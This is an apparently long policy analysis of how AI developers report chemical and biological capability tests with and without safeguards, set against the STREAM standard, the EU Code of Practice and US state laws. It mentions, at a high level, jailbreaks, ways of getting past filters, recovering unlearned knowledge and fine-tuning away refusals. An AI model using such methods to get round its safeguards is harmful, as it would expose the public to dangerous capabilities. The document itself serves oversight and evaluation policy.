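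Confidential access is therefore a good way to check a developer's work in detail, but it is a poor substitute for publishing the scores. Publication has limits too, since the public can't rerun Zero Energy on a model without classifiers. But when a developer and an institute both publish, outsiders can notice when their results point in different directions, as they did for Astra.

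## A reporting standard, and how outside graders score the reports

Outsiders can compare test results only if the reports explain how the testers got them, and some reports omit even the version of the model tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, sets out what companies should report about their tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Most of its eight authors work at METR, SecureBio or GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

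The standard's 28 criteria range from the threat a test relates to to how the company interpreted the result. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further details worth another half. A report that omits part of the minimum gets nothing for that criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

Version 1 of McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers benchmarks, but not red teaming or trials with people. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets make up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, so the standard probably applies to more of Google's testing than of Anthropic's. Its scores also measure only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a badly flawed test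 if it described the test well enough for readers to spot the flaws.

### What the criterion on safeguards requires

To earn half a point on this criterion, a report must state which safeguards were active during each test, such as refusal training, classifiers or unlearning. It must also state whether the testers tried to bypass them or tested only a version with reduced safeguards. For the full point, the report must describe how thorough those attempts were, or explain why there were none, for instance because the model never refused. If refusals affected the test, the report should also indicate how much, for example by stating how many questions the model refused.

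McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company. Its model has refusal training, a filter that blocks outputs containing certain keywords, and unlearning. The testers used 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways of getting past the filter and 3 ways of recovering unlearned knowledge, which took them 240 person-hours over six weeks to develop. On one test with a high refusal rate, they spent another 12 person-hours on methods designed for that test.

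This example describes how hard the testers tried to reduce refusals, but not how many refusals remained. Suppose the model refused 60 of 100 questions at first. If it still refused 40 after the extra work, its score could be far below its real ability. If it refused only two, the score would be a much better estimate. The number of remaining refusals is easy to report and is more informative than the hours spent.

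Two other criteria affect how much readers learn about safeguards.

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | States which versions the company tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the company tested only other versions, also estimates how their capability differs from the released model's |
| Active safeguards | Names the safeguards and states whether testers tried to get round them | Also describes how thorough the attempts were, or why there were none |
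| Alternative test conditions | Gives results under a major change, such as different safeguards or tools, or states that there was no such test | Gives clear summary figures for each condition, or explains why there was no such test |

The estimate of the difference between versions can be a brief description in words. Anthropic said it expected helpful-only Mythos 5 and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, and that would probably be enough. But McCaslin and colleagues suggest a better method, running both versions on a test that is still hard enough to show any difference between them.

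They write that companies should "ideally" test models both with and without safeguards, but none of the three criteria requires it. A company could get full marks on all three by reporting a single score for the released model, describing its attempts to jailbreak the model, and explaining why it tested no other conditions. Readers would know that refusals might have lowered the score, but not what the model could do without them.

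A company can publish results under several conditions without varying the safeguards. In McCaslin and colleagues' example for that criterion, extra software around the model, higher resource limits and repeated sampling raise the score from 47.3% to 63.7%, but the safeguards stay the same.

This is a reasonable limit for a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues didn't want to require much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and describing the test setting takes only a few sentences. Google and xAI could have answered most of the open questions about their tests with such a description. But the standard falls short of what Bowen and colleagues recommend. A small change would close most of the gap by requiring a company that publishes only one of the two results to explain why the other is missing.

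### Whether published scores help attackers

A report can help attackers by revealing dangerous information or by drawing their attention to a dangerous capability. The second risk is the best reason not to publish pre-mitigation scores. A group that can break into only one company will want the most useful weights, and general rankings may not identify them. Two models might be equally good at mathematics and coding while one scores 70% on laboratory troubleshooting and the other 30%. The group could also use scores for each task to learn which steps of an attack the model could help with. A jailbreaker could infer from a large gap between a model's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores that the safeguards block a capability worth the effort of unlocking.

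How much an attacker gains from a published pre-mitigation score depends on how often the released model refuses. If it rarely refuses the questions in a test, anyone can measure its ability through the ordinary service, and outside testers often publish such scores, so withholding the company's figure protects very little. If the model refuses most of the questions, the pre-mitigation score is new information for attackers, but also for other readers, who can't get it any other way.

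Companies can handle this risk in four main ways.

| What the company does | What a reader can check | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes full numbers | Whether the conclusion fits the scores, and how the model compares with experts, earlier models and its own safeguarded version | How capable the model is, and at which tasks if there is a breakdown |
| Publishes a threshold verdict | Whether the verdict is consistent with the company's published rules | Whether the model is in the dangerous group |
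| Publishes a third party's attestation | Who saw the details, and what exactly they confirmed | Little beyond the company's public conclusion |
| Files the results confidentially | At most, that the company filed something | Nothing, unless the filing leaks |

Full numbers are the most useful to readers, who can use them to catch mistakes such as xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on cloning questions. Readers still have to trust that the company ran the test as described. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even from a very detailed report, because the model version, the software around it or the questions may be private.

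A threshold verdict gives readers much less information than a single overall score, and it still helps attackers choose a target. When a company announces that its model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, thieves learn that the weights are worth stealing. Readers don't learn how far past the threshold the model is, or whether the company moved it, as thezvi suspects Anthropic did with CB-2. An overall score also hides which tasks the model is good at, just as a verdict does.

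Under the standard, a company can provide an attestation from another organisation in place of sensitive details. Readers learn much more from "we saw the scores for both versions and agree that they support the conclusion" than from "we received the results", which gives them almost no information. They also need to know whether the company pays the organisation that made the statement.

An attestation can establish that a company did not change its criteria after seeing the scores, which full numbers can't. In another of the standard's invented examples, a company tells the UK and US institutes before testing which results would raise the model's risk level, so the institutes could later confirm that it had kept to those criteria. METR could not have confirmed this for gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't share its thresholds.

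Confidential filings, such as the model reports that developers give to EU authorities, let officials examine details that would be too dangerous to publish. The public then depends on those officials to understand the results and act on them.

The four approaches work better together. A company could publish overall scores for both versions and give the task breakdown and jailbreaks to an institute that attests to them. Attackers would then learn which model is dangerous, as they would from a threshold verdict, but not how best to use it or get past its safeguards. If the weights are not yet secure enough for attackers to know which model is dangerous, the company has a good reason to delay publishing the scores, but not to withhold them permanently.

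### Three reports graded against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited comments from the companies' safety teams. All three had helped write the standard, so their grades are not an independent check of whether its criteria are the right ones.

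| Report | Criteria met at least partially, for individual tests |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for long questions on biological threats |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the grades reflect the companies' earlier practice. They still show that much of the missing information was practical to publish. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria had been at least partly met in one or more of the reports, and 8 had been fully met. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

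None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or specific results that would have disproved its conclusion about the model. For one of its private tests, Anthropic disclosed only that there were 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

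Google's results were hard to interpret because they lacked human scores. Reed and colleagues added scores from published papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test than the model.

OpenAI's virology result shows how much the test format can matter. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later gave them the version it recommends, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while the newer o3 scored 44%, an improvement that didn't appear on the easier version. A company could therefore publish both pre- and post-mitigation scores and still mislead readers if the test was too easy to separate the models.

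### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their overall safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 4 June. The grades therefore do not reflect Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 or OpenAI's on Astra.

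Risk assessment is one of six areas in the index. It covers dangerous capability tests, elicitation, trials with people, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. Experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each, and the institute averages their grades.

The July 2025 edition recorded more directly which model versions companies had tested. The table shows those entries beside the latest grades for risk assessment.

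| Company | Model version tested, July 2025 edition | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpful-only model | C+ |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only model | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | C+ |
| Meta | None mentioned | D+ |
| xAI | No tests reported | D- |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | F |
| Z.ai (then listed as Zhipu AI) | No tests reported | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | F |
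| Mistral | Not listed | F |

Google has the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, a C+, even though its Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't state whether the model could refuse during the CBRN tests. The grade may still be fair, because it covers much more than this question, but readers can't tell from it whether a capability score includes refusals. The entries from 2025 are more useful for that, although they are out of date for some companies. Meta has since used a helpful-only variant, and xAI has published scores that it says exclude safeguards.

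Even the detailed entries can be ambiguous. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute mentioned helpful-only variants for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI may still have been using them, since the entry was only a summary. The same edition noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final safety tests on the version they released. For a capability test, this could mean that the model still had its refusal training.

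The index counts elicitation under risk assessment but counts resistance to attacks and to harmful fine-tuning under current harms, which separates evidence that readers would need to compare. In its main recommendations for 2026, the Future of Life Institute asks several companies for measurable thresholds but asks none to publish results both with and without safeguards.

It also acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. Five of the nine companies answered a survey meant to fill some of the gaps. The survey now includes questions about each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. The answers would help readers judge an attestation.

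Other graders are less helpful for current reports. Zach Stein-Perlman argued on his site AI Lab Watch in 2025 that companies often publish high scores without explaining why they think the model is safe. Reed and colleagues similarly found that no company said what result would disprove its conclusion. But Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers openness about models more generally, and its October 2023 and May 2024 editions came out before OpenAI published the paired results for o1.

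### A complete report of one test

A company could report both results, and the conditions behind them, in half a page. The invented example below uses model A again, which can solve 70 of 100 hazardous tasks and refuses 85% of requests. The ranges in the last row account only for chance variation in a test of 100 tasks, so a team with better methods might still get higher scores.

| Item | Model A, laboratory planning test, 100 tasks |
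|---|---|
| Version | Release candidate of 3 March, and a helpful-only variant made from the same weights; they score 81% and 80% on harmless biology questions |
| Safeguards active | Helpful-only variant: none, and it refused 1 task. Release candidate: refusal training, plus input and output classifiers as of 10 March |
| Pre-mitigation score | 70 tasks solved, one try each |
| Post-mitigation score | 10 tasks solved, one try each; 85 refused or blocked |
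| Result under attack | 31 tasks solved by four testers in 40 hours, with up to ten tries per task; a government institute has seen the methods and confirms the result |
| Uncertainty | 95% ranges: 60–78 without safeguards, 6–17 with safeguards, 23–41 under attack; all three scores are lower bounds |

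## What the law requires in the European Union and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the American states with laws on frontier AI require companies to publish scores both with and without safeguards. The EU comes closest, because its Code of Practice calls for developers to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place and at full capability, but developers submit the comparison to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois require public summaries of risk assessments and largely let developers choose how to test.

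The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". This risk arises from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it could affect public health, safety or security on a large scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) sets out how a developer can meet the Article 55 duties. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the chapter, and they describe the Code as voluntary.

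### A comparison of risks

A developer that signs the Code promises to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to compare the systemic risks when its safety and security mitigations are in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". The developer also has to provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how scores compare across model versions and test settings.

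The first of these duties concerns risks rather than scores. A risk estimate under the Code covers the likelihood and severity of a harm, and the developer can express it as a number or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Meta's paired verdicts on Muse Spark 1.1 have almost exactly this form. A developer could therefore make the comparison without giving a score for either version. It could rate the fully elicited model A as low risk, despite its 70 solved tasks, if it thought hardly anyone would use the model for an attack. The AI Office would need the scores to check that judgment.

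Developers must give the AI Office all relevant results, including those scores, but only from tests they have run. Measure 7.3 doesn't clearly require them to run the same test on both versions. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test how well the safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. These tests must be more thorough the more the developer relies on the safeguards to call the risk acceptable. If a model would be safe without safeguards, the developer can test them lightly, though Bowen and colleagues would want thorough tests even then.

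The second draft changed the wording of the comparison to the plainer phrase "with and without". The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, left out key performance indicators and stated that it had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This made the content of the reports more important.

Testers must do more under the final wording. Under the earlier wording, a developer could have tested a model "without" safeguards by turning off its filters and asking each question once. "Fully elicited" rules that out because it refers to an appendix that requires state-of-the-art elicitation. But the new phrase doesn't explicitly require the safeguards to be off. In the invented report on model A, four testers got the safeguarded version to solve 31 tasks in 40 hours. A developer might call that result fully elicited, even though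 the model can solve 70.

### Whether the Code requires a version that does not refuse

Appendix 3.2 makes that reading hard to defend. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and the techniques it lists include fine-tuning. A thief with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so a developer that considers theft has to do the same or get an equivalent result another way. A developer would also struggle to justify leaving theft out of its scenarios, because the Code requires it to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders.

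For risk assessment, the Code also defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that counted refusals as wrong answers without investigating them would not meet this standard.

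The Code does not require developers to build a helpful-only model. Testers should have access, "as appropriate", to the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". A developer without one could jailbreak the released model, as Meta did with a variant that still refused, or estimate the effect of refusals, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In practice, the Code requires a capability result that refusals have not distorted, but lets developers choose the method. It sets no maximum refusal rate, so its standard is less precise than the "negligible" rate in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

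An exemption in the Code could let refusals distort the results. Developers can skip outside evaluations and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which they judge partly by scores on quick benchmarks. Suppose a successor to model A can solve 80 tasks but refuses 90% of requests. With safeguards on, it would solve about 8 tasks, compared with 10.5 for model A, so it would look safer despite being more capable. The Code should prevent this, because developers using the exemption must run the benchmarks to its usual evaluation standard and know of no other change that materially raises the risk. But officials would have to check which versions of the models produced the scores.

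### What the AI Office and the public receive

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to include the risk comparison or the test results, so officials might not see these until three weeks after launch.

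The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the model refused requests during testing. Five samples would almost certainly include a refusal if the test version refused 85% of requests, but the chance would be only about 41% if it refused 10%. Officials who suspected a problem would then need a larger sample.

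Developers also have to describe each version they offer and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks. For example, Anthropic would have to cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI would have to cover both the public version of Astra and the one for approved defenders.

The public gets much less information. Developers publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards only at a high level, so it can leave out all scores.

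After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards if there is one. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless the findings would materially increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore publish a pre-mitigation score that the developer had not published. But the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators and can let fewer people use the less protected version.

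### Signatories and enforcement

The companies that signed the Code include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to fragments of the Commission's list reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. According to the same page, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the duties described here.

Companies that didn't sign the Code still have to comply with Article 55, but they can show compliance in other ways. The comparison in Measure 7.3 comes from the Code, not the Act, so for these companies it is at most a guide to what the AI Office might expect. Even for companies that signed, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the Act.

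The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but that the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now ask companies for information, seek access to a model or have one recalled. Access is especially useful for checking a pre-mitigation score, because officials could test for refusals themselves.

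### California: the results of tests the developer chooses

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down, risk assessments and reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose recommendations became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports.

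Legislators amended SB 53 to simplify its disclosure rules and merge the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", according to another bill analysis from the California Legislature. This affects what developers have to report, because good safeguards can lower a model's risk without changing its capabilities. A duty to report on risk is therefore easier to meet with results from the safeguarded model.

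California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they apply mitigations "based on the results of assessments". When they release a model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under that framework, "the results of those assessments", and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

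This wording gives some support to the view that a developer needs to test a model before applying mitigations. The mitigations are supposed to follow from the assessment, and a test that the model mostly refuses to answer can't show whether it has a dangerous capability. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's "storage" of a model, so an assessment should arguably consider what a thief could do with the weights.

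SB 53 doesn't specify how to carry out an assessment. A developer has to summarise the results of whatever assessments its own framework provides for. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for them. If a framework called only for tests of the release candidate, with its refusal training and filters active, the developer could probably comply by summarising those results.

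The ban on misleading statements may be more useful. Developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Suppose model A's developer wrote that the model "could solve only 10 of 100 hazardous tasks" but left out that it had refused most of the others. This would mislead readers about what someone who stole the model could do with it. It would be accurate to say that the released version solved 10 tasks with its safeguards on. The ban therefore gives developers a reason to label their results properly, but does not give them a reason to publish results both with and without safeguards.

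Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could withhold a pre-mitigation score on public safety grounds, and readers would at least learn that it had removed something. But because SB 53 requires only summaries, a developer might leave the score out without treating the omission as a redaction.

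SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises testing without refusals, the company would break the law by not doing it, unless it first changed the framework. It would then have to justify the change publicly within 30 days. OpenAI promised refusal-free testing in its Preparedness Framework, but the document it wrote to meet Californian and European law has no such rule. A regulator could argue that the Preparedness Framework counts too, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI could answer that it had published a different document to comply with the law.

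SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains an exception that affects the marginal risk argument OpenAI used when it released gpt-oss. The definition excludes risk from information only if people can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A Californian developer therefore can't use the exception just because a rival open-weight model gives the same help, though it could still argue that its own model wouldn't contribute materially to any harm.

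Some information goes only to the state of California. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Employees may work with versions with fewer safeguards than the product, so the summaries could cover risks that post-mitigation scores don't describe.

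### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on assessments, results, redactions and misleading statements are almost the same as California's, so reporting only results measured with safeguards in place would probably satisfy it too. Its wording on frameworks is slightly stronger because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

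The larger difference is that New York can expand its rules without a new law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask developers which version of a model they tested, how often it refused, and what it scored without safeguards, though the Act doesn't oblige it to.

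Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes. If the detailed wording is as close to California's as these similarities suggest, a developer could also comply in Illinois without reporting a pre-mitigation result.

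Illinois goes further than the other states on verification. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). If a company's framework promises tests without refusals, an auditor could check whether the model refused during those tests. If the framework does not mention refusals, the company may pass its audit with a score that includes them.

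New York and Illinois can penalize a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties, so the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a company to publish an embarrassing score. A company might worry more about being found to have misled the public.

| Text | Start date | What the developer reports on its tests | Could it report safeguarded results alone? |
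|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules since 2 August 2026 | Risk comparison and all relevant results to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Not to the AI Office, on the most natural reading; probably in the public summary |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public summaries of assessments and their results | Probably, if it labels them accurately |
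| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Probably, unless the state adds a rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Public summaries of assessments, plus audit results | Probably |

### The federal question

Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, now that there are three. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies, and SB 53 is an obvious model for one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against this because "mere transparency is insufficient" if nobody verifies what companies report. SB 53's main gap on testing is that developers can decide which version of a model to assess, and copying the law would extend that gap to the whole country.

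California and New York can both let a developer meet its duty to report serious safety incidents by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least about as strict. Neither state offers such a substitute for the published summaries of test results, so a federal agency's guidance on pre-mitigation testing would not replace the state duties. Developers might still have to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate that guidance, because both laws require them to describe how they use national standards.

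### Arguments for and against a legal duty to report both results

California's legislature gave a reason for such laws in SB 53, finding that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, although the largest had already published frameworks voluntarily. Developers also report pre-mitigation results inconsistently, as the contrast between Meta's reports and Google's shows. They can also drop voluntary practices, as OpenAI did with its post-mitigation ratings.

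A legal duty would also help companies that are candid. If model A's developer reports a score of 70 without safeguards, and a rival with an equally capable model publishes only its score of 10 with safeguards, the first company looks more reckless and has a reason to stop publishing the higher score. If every developer had to report both scores, neither company would be at a disadvantage for being open. The requirement would add little work for companies that already test helpful-only versions, and would fall mainly on those whose reports leave the most questions unanswered.

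But legislators could easily write the duty badly. A rule that required the same test twice would bring back the method OpenAI called flawed, and a developer could comply by asking the safeguarded model each question once. "Without safeguards" is also hard to define, especially for a developer that has filtered its training data and has no unfiltered model to test. A workable definition would depend on how often the test version refuses. It would also let the test version keep protections that remove knowledge when the released weights lack that knowledge too.

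Requiring every covered company to build a helpful-only model would create another set of dangerous weights at each one, including those with weak security. The Code avoids this by calling for access to such a version only if it already exists. It also scales its demands to the risk and lets smaller companies report in less detail. An American law that applied a single rule to every model could make developers spend scarce expert time on models that are far from dangerous.

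Compulsory publication could also help attackers choose a target, but a law could limit that danger by reserving the detailed results for officials.

Some opponents of AI legislation think it is too early. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Limited evidence is a better argument against requiring a particular safeguard than against requiring test results, which would provide some of the missing evidence. But the results have to be reliable, and the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation applies here too, because without an audit or access to the model, a second result would be as hard to check as the first.

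Despite the objections, there is a good case for a narrow reporting duty. A developer would give the regulator a capability result from a version that hardly ever refuses, the refusal rate, and the results of a serious attack on the released version. It would publish the overall figures or explain why it had withheld them. New York's new office could probably introduce such a rule under its existing powers.
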